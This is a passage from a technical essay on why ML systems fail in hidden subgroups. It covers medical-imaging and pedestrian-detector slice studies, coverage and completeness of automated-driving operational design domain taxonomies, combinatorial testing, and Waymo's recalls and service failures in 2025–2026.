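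However, the software was given the network's predictions, which alone can make sensitivity differ more between groups. Suppose a program put every image that the network labeled positive into one group and all the others into a second. Sensitivity would be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, however good the network was. The worst group in the study is close to the first of these. The network labeled almost every image in it positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly labeled only 2% of the normal ones negative. The network's accuracy in this group was 61% because 61% of the images showed an enlarged heart.

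This group was also the only one whose AUC differed significantly from the rest. Its images all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower the AUC by itself. The result is a useful warning that the network's positive calls are often wrong, but Bissoto and colleagues could not find a patient characteristic that explained the group.

Other groups look more like types of patient, though the evidence for them is weaker. In one that contained many heavy men, the network found 10% of the enlarged hearts, plus or minus ten points, which implies that the group had only a few dozen enlarged hearts. Two groups with similar records, both associated with tubes and other medical devices, had sensitivities of 39% and 15%. The difference may have a cause that nobody recorded, but the margin of error on the 39% was 18 points.

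Pacemakers were common in the group with the second-lowest accuracy. When the researchers retrained the network to do better on this group, balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for diseased and healthy cases) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 images with pacemaker labels. With so few images, this gain could easily be due to chance.

The groups also depend on the model used to describe the images. With a general-purpose image model, none of the 15 groups had a link to lung disease, while four did with a model trained on medical images. Both versions produced a group of predicted positives with an accuracy of 61%.

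### When the attributes are missing

Hospitals and manufacturers often lack the records to check a model's performance on even ordinary groups. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 19% of medical AI devices approved in the United States report results by age, and fewer than 4% give any information on race or ethnicity.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, try to fill this gap with a method called CAPRA. A model estimates a fixed list of attributes, such as age, sex or image quality, from each image. The researchers adjust these estimates using a small set of images whose true values they know, then measure performance in the estimated groups. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from labelling 2% to 5% of the images.

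The estimated groups can hide a failure as well as reveal one. On skin lesions, the performance gap was 33.4 percentage points between groups based on the true records, but only 10.8 points between CAPRA's groups. On chest X-rays, CAPRA's groups overstated the gap, giving 22.5 points compared with 6.3 for the true records. Clusters based on the images alone gave a gap of 81.3 points on the same X-rays. Li and colleagues mark a smaller gap as the better result in this comparison, while Bissoto and colleagues treat a larger one as a sign that clustering has worked. The size of the gap isn't enough to determine which grouping is better, because a grouping can produce a huge gap without revealing what went wrong.

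Li and colleagues also used CAPRA to help train other models. On skin lesions, the model with the highest balanced accuracy reached 76.2%, but it classified only 52.6% of images correctly in its worst group. CAPRA might have exposed the chest-drain problem if someone had listed drains as an attribute, but it can't add attributes to its own list. Li and colleagues warn that broad claims about hidden groups should wait for more outside testing.

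### Differences that people may not see

A hidden group might not correspond to anything a doctor would notice. Any image can be broken down into patterns of light and dark at different spatial frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail and noise. The balance between them can vary with the X-ray machine and the processing software.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, measured the strength of each frequency in every image, averaged over all directions, and grouped images with similarly shaped frequency profiles. They trained networks on X-rays from one source and tested them on three others. For detecting fluid around the lungs in the NIH dataset, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.86 in slices by age, sex and camera view, but 0.645 in the worst frequency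 group.

That group seems to be the outliers, which the researchers made by merging every cluster of fewer than ten images, because its AUC matches the one they report for the outliers. Its members have unusual profiles, but not necessarily the same one, as in a slice called "other". Performance on the outliers was worse than average in seven of nine combinations of dataset and disease, and better in two. The comparison with age and sex doesn't give the group's size or a margin of error.

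A separate check with random groups is more convincing. Small groups always differ somewhat by chance, so Halimi and colleagues also divided the images at random into groups with the same sizes and proportions of disease. The AUCs of the frequency groups varied more than those of the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much, so chance alone could produce at least about half of the variation. Some of the rest may reflect differences between hospitals, because this check pooled images from all four sources.

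On test images from the same source as the training data, performance was not markedly worse on the outliers. This is weak evidence that the problem was absent, because there were only 256 of these test images for each disease. But it suggests that a developer could search familiar data for hidden groups, find none, and still have one appear at the next hospital.

### Pedestrian detectors

Tests like the one with planted marks are harder to find for driving. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), most benchmarks for discovering weak slices involve classifying whole images and lack labelled failure groups for individual objects in a scene.

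*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, by Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), closely resembles the medical studies. They used CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, to label pedestrians by age, sex, skin color, clothing color and blur. They then looked for high error rates across these attributes and the recorded degree of occlusion, alone and in pairs. They left out pedestrians who appeared very small because distance would have dominated the results.

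On BDD100K, a large set of road images, a detector had an estimated error rate of 22% for a group containing 14% of the pedestrians, against an average of about 5.7%. If that estimate is right, this group accounts for more than half of the detector's errors. A different network, tested on another set of street images, had an estimated error rate of 10.5% for a group containing 9% of the pedestrians, against an average of about 1.5%. Occlusion, skin color and clothing color recurred in the weak groups of both networks. All three were on the researchers' list of attributes, so only testers who had no slice for these groups would have missed them.

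CLIP often gets the labels wrong, which mixes cases the model handles well into groups it handles badly and makes those groups look better than they are. Gannamaneni and colleagues measured this effect on 202,599 photographs of celebrities with reliable labels. A network that recognised a person in 94.4% of the photographs failed on 69% of women wearing hats. With CLIP's labels, the failure rate for this group appeared to be 38%, and a statistical correction raised it to 61%. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected rate was 69%, but the true rate was 51%. The corrected figures for pedestrians could be off by similar amounts in either direction.

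Pose can also define a hidden group. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that all the pedestrian detectors it covers miss people with their legs together significantly more often than people with their legs apart. They also do worse on people seen from the side. A slice called "pedestrians in daylight" would mix these poses, since it includes both people waiting at the kerb and people crossing in front of the car.

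### Choosing groups after seeing the errors

Anyone can produce a group with a 100% failure rate by collecting only failures. *VISLIX* (2025) includes a milder case. An expert using this interactive tool searched for cars in snow, then adjusted a slider until the group contained five false alarms and eight missed cars. The detector had found 27% of the cars in the group, or three out of 11. A different slider position would have given a different rate. It is reasonable to suspect that snow is a problem for this detector, but testing that would require new images of snow.

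Picking the worst of several groups exaggerates its failure rate, even if nobody adjusts the group boundaries. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% in every group, and a tester measures 15 groups of 50 cases each. The worst group will typically show a failure rate of about 18%. Measuring that group again on fresh data would remove the exaggeration.

A poor choice of groups can also make a failure look smaller. Hüger's audit identified small pedestrians and crowds from the boxes that a detector drew around people. If the detector detected nobody in a frame, that frame could not enter either slice. The detector missed 87.3% of pedestrians in the 200 frames with the highest risk scores and 95.5% in 200 random frames, so the high-risk frames had the lower miss rate. His tagging method probably explains at least part of this difference. Hüger warns that such tags may share the weaknesses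 of the detector under test.

### Large gaps and serious harm

Even a gap that is certainly real may do little harm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think the poor results on degenerative joint disease are unlikely to matter to patients, because the finding is rarely urgent or unexpected. But the AUC for that disease is 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 for collapsed lungs without a drain, where a miss could be fatal.

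A similar problem arises with *PMMA* (2026), a set of images of pedestrians who use mobility aids. Detectors scored worst on people with canes, largely because they confused them with pedestrians without mobility aids. This mistake would matter little in a car that brakes for any person, but it would matter in a car that gives people with canes more time to cross.

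## Can a taxonomy of operating conditions be covered, and can it be complete?

To leave fewer groups hidden, a tester can start with a longer list of conditions. For automated driving, the main international list is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a taxonomy mainly for vehicles that drive themselves only under stated conditions. It arranges the attributes of the road environment in a hierarchy. Static attributes include the type of road, its geometry, junctions and signs. Dynamic attributes include the weather, the light, other road users and wireless connections. An earlier British specification, BSI PAS 1883, has the same purpose. According to Shakeri, both describe terrain and infrastructure, environmental phenomena such as weather, and traffic.

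The contents of such a list are partly a matter of choice. Shakeri writes that one standard might include the type of asphalt because it affects handling, while another might leave it out as too detailed. AVSC, an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, has separate headings for road surfaces and for movable roadside objects, and has developers begin with the network of roads that the vehicle will use. According to prostep's *Fact Sheet* on ISO 34503, the standard gives buyers and regulators a "minimum set of ODD attributes" to refer to. A shared minimum is useful, but each developer still has to work out which other attributes matter.

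In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) give a much longer list, drawn from their work on autonomous vehicle projects. Guidance from the US road-safety regulator had named road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik found that the "other" constraints were extensive and hard to list without experience. Their own list includes blue stop signs, lanes that change direction at certain hours, temporary rules for hurricane evacuations, chairs people put out to hold parking spaces, and squashed insects on a sensor. They still call it "almost certainly incomplete". Its main purpose is to stop developers from overlooking factors the industry already knows about, which doesn't require a complete list.

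### Coverage and completeness

Coverage is the share of the listed conditions, or of their combinations, that the tests include. A list is complete if it contains every condition that matters to safety. If a list has 40 conditions and the tests include all of them, coverage is 100%, even if 400 conditions matter to safety. If someone then adds a newly discovered condition to the list, coverage drops to 40 out of 41, or 97.6%, although neither the tests nor the vehicle has changed. A developer who never looks for new conditions will therefore find it easier to stay at 100%.

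Researchers don't all use the words this way. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) count only the tests that the vehicle passes and divide that number by the smallest number of tests that its ODD requires. Engineers can know that smallest number only if they agree on how much of the ODD each test represents, and Zhao and colleagues admit that assuming such agreement is optimistic.

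Researchers can also easily define coverage in terms of everything that could happen and then measure it against a list. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset contains all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. But it measures whether driving footage contains any of 95 types of conflict, such as a near-collision from behind or a car turning across another's path. The types come from a large study of human drivers.

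A model labels each clip of about ten seconds yes or no for each of 95 types of conflict. A clip of a hazard that fits none of the types would get 95 noes, the same as an uneventful clip. Conflicts that human drivers get into are a sensible place to start, but they may not include every way an automated vehicle can get into trouble.

### An experiment on German motorways

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) give the clearest demonstration of coverage without completeness in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They used drone footage of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one, and software found more than 200,000 episodes that belonged to any of ten scenario categories. The categories included following a vehicle at a steady speed, another vehicle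 cutting in, and merging into an occupied lane.

The researchers then attached 18 tags that describe the surrounding vehicles. The tags give the type of vehicle (car or truck), its position, whether it is much slower or faster, and whether it is accelerating, braking or changing lanes. Their coverage score is

Coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

Here N(L, C) is the number of recorded episodes in category C with tag L, and n is the number the tester wants for each pairing of a tag with a category. The sum runs over all the pairings. Taking the smaller of n and N(L, C) means a surplus in one pairing can't make up for a shortage in another. If n is 10, a pairing with 40,000 episodes counts as 10 and one with four counts as four.

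The 18 tags and ten categories make 180 pairings. The rarest had 12 episodes, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. If the tester requires 100 episodes per pairing instead, nine pairings fall short, and the score calculated from the published counts is about 96.6%.

None of the 18 tags concerns weather, light or the road surface, so the score would have been the same if it had never rained during the recordings. There is no tag for motorcycles either, because the two vehicle tags match the two types of vehicle in the dataset. A tester who takes the list from the data can expect the data to cover it. Some pairings are also covered by definition, since every episode of following a vehicle has a vehicle ahead in the same lane. A reader who saw only the 100% score would not learn about these limits. De Gelder and colleagues were demonstrating a method, and they advise users to take the tags from the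 ODD description and, if necessary, to score matters such as weather separately.

They also measured how much of the driving the ten categories described. At least one of the ten kinds of episode was in progress at about 75% of the recorded instants, and the remaining quarter belonged to no category.

The explanation seems harmless. At those instants, no vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions, or no other vehicle was nearby. Adding one category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would have raised the score to 100%. The researchers had to examine the data to learn this, because the score would also have been 75% if vehicles had been driving the wrong way during the missing quarter. The extra category is also defined by an absence, much like a slice called "other", so it would group a car on a clear road with a car approaching a mattress in an empty lane.

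De Gelder and colleagues warn that coarse categories can trivially reach 100% coverage. For example, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would together include every instant of every drive. Software errors can also raise the score, since a cut-in that never happened still counts as an episode if the software detects one, while missed episodes lower it.

Another of their scores, which is harder to satisfy, is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one episode. It was 100% only for vehicles ahead in the same lane within ten metres. At 15 metres it was lower, because in a traffic jam the second vehicle ahead can be that close. Vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any of the ten categories, although such a vehicle might be about to move into the same gap as the automated car. The same footage and categories can therefore give full coverage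 or much less, depending on what the tester counts.

Adding categories to describe the footage better makes a high tag score harder to reach, because some of the new categories will contain few episodes. De Gelder and colleagues don't think a score of 100% is always necessary. Another vehicle is far less likely to cut in on a single-lane road, so an empty pairing of the two may reflect the road rather than a gap in the data. Somebody has to decide which empty pairings matter, because the score doesn't show this.

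### Combinations

Even a complete list of single conditions would leave their combinations to be tested. Suppose a taxonomy has 20 attributes with four possible values each. That gives 80 single conditions, which a tester can easily cover. There are 190 pairs of attributes, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 3,040 pairs of values. Combining all 20 attributes gives 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², combinations. A simulator that ran one test per second would need about 35,000 years to try them all. If 99% of them were impossible, such as heavy snow on a hot day, the rest would still take about 350 years.

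Each combination can also happen in many ways. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, point out that developers need a finite set of scenario classes, but each class usually contains infinitely many concrete scenarios. For example, a left turn in front of an oncoming car can happen at any combination of speeds and distances. They propose ways to score how varied a set of simulated tests is by comparing the vehicles' paths, which helps testers avoid repeating nearly identical left turns. Their method assumes that someone already has a set of classes that covers the ODD.

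Testing single conditions well doesn't make up for leaving out their combinations. Suppose a camera misses 2% of pedestrians when it faces a low sun and none otherwise. The tester records the time of day and the direction of travel, and includes the same number of pedestrians for each combination of the two.

| Pedestrians missed | Driving east | Driving west | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
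| Morning | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Evening | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Both times | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The morning, evening, eastbound and westbound slices each have a 1% failure rate, so all four pass a 1% limit and comparing them reveals no problem. Only splitting the data by both time and direction shows that the camera fails in two of the four combinations and never in the other two.

If the taxonomy had an attribute for glare, one slice would be enough to reveal the problem. The same failure can therefore be an untested combination in one taxonomy and a single condition in another. A tester whose taxonomy has no glare attribute can still find the problem by combining other attributes, if the taxonomy includes the right ones.

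The hidden failure rate can be much higher for combinations of more attributes. If the attributes are independent and each has four equally common values, a combination of two values makes up a quarter of the slice for either one. With a 1% limit, the t/q bound allows the model to fail on 4% of that combination. The bound rises to 16% for three values and 64% for four. With five, the model could fail every time and still pass every single-attribute slice.

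Koopman and Fratrik want developers to consider combinations across four areas: the ODD, the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, its manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. Developers should either exclude each combination from the intended operation or make sure the vehicle can handle it. They warn that some combinations can be dangerous even when developers have dealt with each factor separately. They also caution against dismissing combinations as unlikely. A combination that arises once in a million journeys would occur about every ten days in a fleet that makes 100,000 journeys a day.

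### Testing every pair

Combinatorial testing fits many combinations into few tests. Each test sets all 20 attributes at once, so it includes 190 pairs of values. Covering all 3,040 pairs takes at least 16 tests, because any two attributes have 16 combinations of values and a test can include only one of them. In practice, a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. Covering every pair in this way is called pairwise testing, and SMIRK's developers used it to choose their 25 braking tests. Zhao and colleagues mention the general method, t-wise testing, among the ways to approach full coverage with a limited sample.

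Pairwise testing finds every failure only under two strong assumptions: each failure depends on no more than two attributes, and any test that includes the harmful pair of values produces the failure. A failure that affects only children running straight across the road depends on three values, so SMIRK's 25 tests could include every pair and still miss it.

Testers can cover triples instead. The example with 20 attributes has 72,960 triples of values, and covering them takes at least 64 tests. Each attribute added to the combinations being covered multiplies this minimum by four. The assumption about failures becomes weaker at each step, but testers still need it until they cover every combination of all 20 attributes. Real glare involves more conditions than the glare example, since it also requires a clear sky and a sun at about the height of the camera's view.

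A bigger problem for a neural network is that a harmful combination may cause only occasional failures. In the glare example, each test of driving east in the morning with a pedestrian present has a 2% chance of a miss, so a tester would need about 150 such tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Including every pair in the 20-attribute taxonomy that often takes at least 2,400 tests, and including every triple takes at least 9,600. A simulator can run that many, but the tests must be independent, and they won't reveal the failure if the simulated sun doesn't affect the simulated camera as the real sun affects a real one.

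Some engineers prefer proof to testing. Reachability analysis uses a mathematical model of motion to compute every state a vehicle could reach, so it can cover infinitely many speeds and distances at once. Zhao and colleagues rate such formal methods above simulated tests and road tests for coverage, if the model is suitable, but below both for realism. A proof that a car will always brake in time for a pedestrian also tends to assume that the car has correctly located the pedestrian. Such a proof can establish safety for every combination of conditions in the model, but it can't show that the model includes the conditions that matter.

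### Deriving the list

One way to try to guarantee completeness is to start with a few categories that include everything and subdivide them. Many descriptions of traffic divide the scene into layers. Putze and colleagues refer to a six-layer model whose fourth layer contains the moving road users, while other layers contain the road, the roadside structures and the weather. If the layers together include everything physical that a vehicle can meet, nothing physical it meets can fall outside them.

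This argument works for the top level of the list, where completeness is easy to achieve. The category of moving road users included electric scooters before anyone had built one, but knowing that would not have led a tester to put them in the test data. The categories have to be specific enough for a tester to know what to test, and lists that specific leave things out.

Czarnecki (2026), in *Systematizing the Unusual*, describes a more thorough derivation called GOBI. He starts with a structured list of things found on and around roads, such as cargo, trailers, traffic lights and manholes. He combines each with many dozens of guidewords, such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning" and "exploding", and discards the combinations that make no sense. The New York fire department responded to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018, so "exploding manhole" is a valid combination even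 though it may look like nonsense.

Czarnecki then searches for real recordings of each hazard, mostly from dashboard cameras, and adds any other hazards he comes across. His catalogue has at least 347 hazardous conditions. Only about 100 came from the first systematic pass, even though language models helped propose candidates. He found the rest while searching for and analysing the recordings.

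This is good evidence that derivation alone leaves a lot out, but the ratio exaggerates how much if some of the later entries are finer versions of earlier ones. The number of entries depends on how finely Czarnecki divides the hazards, and he describes a recurring choice between many specialised categories and a few general ones. His manhole hazards include a bouncing cover, a fire, a surge of water and a pedestrian climbing out. Still, combining two lists can produce only combinations of their items. If "manhole" were missing from the list of things, applying guidewords to that list would not produce the hazard of an exploding manhole.

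The recordings have their own gaps. People share striking videos, which helps with finding rare events, but some events are much easier to record than others. Czarnecki found many recordings of people riding on the outside of cars but few of earthquakes on bridges. Most of the recordings come from the United States and Canada, and hazards vary by place. For example, people ride on the roofs of vans much more often in parts of Africa and South-East Asia. Almost all the recordings involve human drivers, so problems peculiar to automated vehicles are less likely to appear. Czarnecki accepts that the catalogue is still incomplete and needs continual additions.

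Hazard analysis can also begin with the vehicle instead of the road. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a team looks for unsafe control actions, such as braking too late or steering into an occupied lane. A car has few controls, so the team could plausibly list every type of unsafe action, but it would still have to identify the road conditions that might lead to one. Czarnecki suggests using GOBI before STPA to supply those conditions, so the gaps in the catalogue carry over into the STPA.

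Czarnecki wants the catalogue to include all reasonably foreseeable hazards in the intended ODD, rather than everything that could happen, and he expects an automated vehicle to handle any of them at least as safely as a skilful and alert human driver could. A developer can reasonably hope to meet that standard, and a regulator can judge whether the developer has made a serious effort. But a catalogue can be complete by this standard and still omit a hazard that could kill someone, if no reasonable person would have foreseen it.

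In *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) also aim for sufficient rather than absolute completeness, and propose a method for arguing that a set of scenario descriptions achieves it. They treat completeness separately from coverage, which they define relative to an ODD or a set of scenarios that someone has already chosen. They are right to separate the two, because even full coverage of the chosen ODD or scenarios can't justify choosing them.

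Such an argument might cite the layers the developers considered, their hazard analysis and the recordings they searched. This could give a reviewer good reasons to trust the list and a place to look for omissions, but it would not produce a percentage. De Gelder and colleagues, who discuss the method, leave measuring completeness to future research. They also use "completeness" in a slightly different sense, to mean that the driving data and the scenarios taken from it have no missing information, such as the path of a vehicle that the camera failed to record. By that standard, data can be complete for an ODD that leaves out an important condition.

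### Open roads and fixed routes

Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that it is "inherently impossible" to define an ODD that describes every situation a vehicle must cope with. Developers need a finite description, so they have to divide the world into relevant and irrelevant parts. In the paper's view, every such division is wrong because anything physically possible can happen. Marko and colleagues accept that developers know the typical conditions on motorways and can identify the relevant ones with high confidence, but a small chance always remains that the vehicle will meet something the developers overlooked, such as a cyclist.

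This argument proves less than it appears to, because a finite list can include a strange event under a general heading. "Object on the road" includes cyclists, sofas and things that nobody has invented yet. But a finite list can't describe every event so precisely that one test under a heading represents all the others. Testers therefore have to choose between general headings, which omit nothing but put very different cases in the same slice, and detailed headings, which have more uniform slices but are bound to omit something. Hamlet and Taylor's homogeneous slices would require detailed headings, so a list of them would be incomplete.

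A general heading can be good enough if the same response is safe for everything under it. A shuttle that travels at walking pace can stop for any object on its route, so its developers don't need a separate entry for sofas, but they do need evidence that it detects objects of every shape and material. A car on a motorway can't brake hard for everything, because it could cause a collision by braking hard for a drink can. Koopman and Fratrik list bouncing drink cans, dust clouds and falling leaves among the things a vehicle might wrongly treat as obstacles. A faster vehicle has to make finer distinctions, so its developers need a longer list.

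The fixed features of a narrow domain are also easier to list completely. The automated shuttles that Marko and colleagues describe follow routes that their operators have already proved, many of them at low speed. AVSC's procedure suits these shuttles well because developers first identify the route, then describe its infrastructure, and then state the restrictions on its use. On a two-kilometre route, a team can walk past every junction, sign and slope. Its claim to have listed every fixed feature would be believable, and an inspector could check it in an afternoon.

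The same team has much less control over what comes onto the route. Koopman introduced his work with Fratrik by warning that validation takes far more than geo-fencing (restricting a vehicle to a mapped area). Their list of things that might enter such an area includes street festivals, funeral processions, farm animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. They see it as good news that a vehicle with a limited ODD won't have to deal with every item. But a boundary on a map doesn't keep anything out, so an item can be left off the list only if something about the route keeps it away, as a wall does with cattle.

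Narrowing an ODD also helps less with testing its conditions than with listing them. Zhao and colleagues say that neither road tests nor simulations can cover every possible scenario, even in a small ODD. The shuttle's route may have only six junctions, but people can cross them at any speed and angle, in any light and in any number.

A list can be complete with certainty only in an artificial domain. SMIRK's developers could in principle list every object in their simulator, but they would still be uncertain whether the simulator contains everything that matters on a real road.

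Roads also change after the developers finish the list. Marko and colleagues cite new traffic signs and rules as reasons why manufacturers must keep updating vehicles already in use. Shakeri notes that new attributes and new classes of object may appear. A claim that the list is complete therefore needs a date. The team with the two-kilometre route can reinspect it every year and notice a new roundabout, but a new type of vehicle could arrive the day after an inspection. The rate at which testers find new kinds of situation gives some idea of how many remain, at least while the road stays the same.

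### The designed domain and the actual one

A vehicle may meet conditions outside its ODD. The conditions it actually meets are its "target operational domain" in ISO 34503, and de Gelder and colleagues stress that it has to deal safely with all of them, not only those in its ODD. They leave it to future research to measure how much of the target domain an ODD covers. A coverage figure of 100% normally measures how much of the ODD the tests cover, so it doesn't show how much of the target domain was included in the ODD.

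Shakeri's motorway example shows that a taxonomy can be covered without being complete. His formal statement "pedestrian present = false" began as the verbal condition that pedestrians are prohibited. But people may still walk on a motorway despite the law, for example when a driver gets out after a breakdown. An automated vehicle that encounters the driver is then outside its operational design domain (ODD), even though it is still on the motorway and within the speed limit. Its developers could have covered every combination in the ODD without once testing how the vehicle responds to a person.

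ISO 34503 includes monitoring the attributes of a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The vehicle checks whether current conditions still satisfy its ODD, and if they don't, it can hand over to a human driver or come to a safe stop. This is a sound approach for rain or darkness, which sensors can measure and developers can test. It is harder for pedestrians, because a monitor that relies on the pedestrian detector will report that no pedestrian is present whenever the detector misses one.

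The monitor has no statement to check for an unlisted condition, so a vehicle can satisfy every statement in its ODD while driving in circumstances its developers never imagined. Marko and colleagues conclude that, even in simple environments, automated vehicles must be able to cope with things nobody has tested them on.

One approach is to have software flag any input that looks unlike the training data, which doesn't require a name for the condition. But looking unfamiliar is not the same as being outside the ODD. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected many images of the construction worker, although adult men were within its ODD.

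## Were the failures seen in service outside the listed conditions?

If unlisted conditions are the main danger, they should often turn up among the failures of vehicles already on the road. Some people in the industry expect this. Tech Brew quotes Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, calling rare and odd situations "the unknowns". Ed Olson, who runs the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that developers can't succeed by collecting such situations and training on each one, because vehicles keep meeting new ones.

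Public records from 2025 and 2026 allow a small test of this idea. They describe five kinds of failure by Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities. Waymo doesn't publish a full list of the conditions it tests, but if its cars already had a rule for a condition or could detect it, somebody at the company had thought of it.

### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before going. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about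 5:55 pm.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way.

Waymo's developers had plainly thought of dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, so a slice for dark lights might well have passed. The trouble came from the number of cars that needed help at once. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 evenly spaced requests arrive each minute, no car has to queue, but at 25 the queue grows by five cars a minute, even though each car recognises dark lights as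 well as before.

As far as the public record shows, this was an untested combination of dark traffic lights, a large fleet and a limited number of assistants. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The condition was arguably also unlisted, because a taxonomy that describes only the road has no attribute for the length of a support centre's queue, and a tester who evaluates one car at a time can't define a slice for it.

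Discussing the power cut with Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the automated-driving researcher Phil Koopman regards handling one dead traffic light as the bare minimum, and thinks developers should then ask what happens if they all go out. If 98% of the cars in a fleet of 1,000 cope, 20 are still in trouble. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human drivers react in different ways. A failure rate measured one car at a time can therefore greatly understate the chance that many cars will fail at once.

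### Stopped school buses

Waymo described its school-bus failures to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. They also had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, some cars slowed or stopped for a bus, but their software then classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and they drove on before the bus had finished loading or unloading.

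The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions. School-bus encounters were a listed condition that the cars handled badly, and they contained a hidden subgroup, those in which the software classified the car as being in the way. The features that caused the problem had existed before August without producing this behaviour, so a pass on an earlier release would not have ruled out the failure in the new one. A tester who repeated the school-bus tests on the new release could still have missed the failure by ending each test once the car had stopped.

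Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's question included the exact condition, so an incomplete list can't explain this failure.

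The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

### Floodwater, closed lanes and a police officer

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed, as Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that floodwater from a creek swept the car away.

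The car would have passed a test of flood detection, because it detected the water before responding wrongly. According to Waymo, the defect occurs on higher-speed roads, where its cars might slow down for floodwater without stopping. The case is a listed condition handled badly if Waymo had tested flooding and road speed together, and an untested combination if it had not.

That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. This sensible precaution also changed the operational design domain (ODD), so a failure on such a road when it flooded, previously inside the ODD, could now count as outside it.

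Waymo cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's remedy was to "improve" recognition of construction zones and give them higher priority over other hazards, which suggests that the earlier software already had some provision for them. These failures therefore appear to fall within a listed condition that the cars handled badly.

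The remaining failure involved a police officer directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, the officer was then temporarily obscured, and a collision followed. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that the officer had waved the car to a stop, that crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and that the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

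If that account is right, the failure depended on two ordinary conditions, an officer and a blocked view, occurring in a particular order. The car had to keep obeying the officer's instruction after losing sight of the officer. A slice of still images can't test that, however many officers it contains. The tester would need to treat the whole sequence as one input, as Frankl and colleagues suggest. Whether Waymo had run such a test is not public.

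Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives another example of how ordinary things can combine. A car at a fixed stop sign should stop and then go when the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough of both scenes for a network to tell them apart.

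### How specific a list has to be

For each failure, the table lists a condition that Waymo's cars already had some provision for and a narrower condition that fits what went wrong.

| Failure | Condition already provided for | Narrower condition |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Dark traffic light | Dark lights while many cars are waiting for remote help |
| School buses | Stopped school bus | Stopped bus when the car believes it is blocking a priority vehicle |
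| Flood | Water that may be impassable | Such water on a higher-speed road |
| Closed lanes | Freeway construction zone | Construction zone with another hazard nearby |
| Police officer | Officer's directions | Officer hidden from view after giving a direction |

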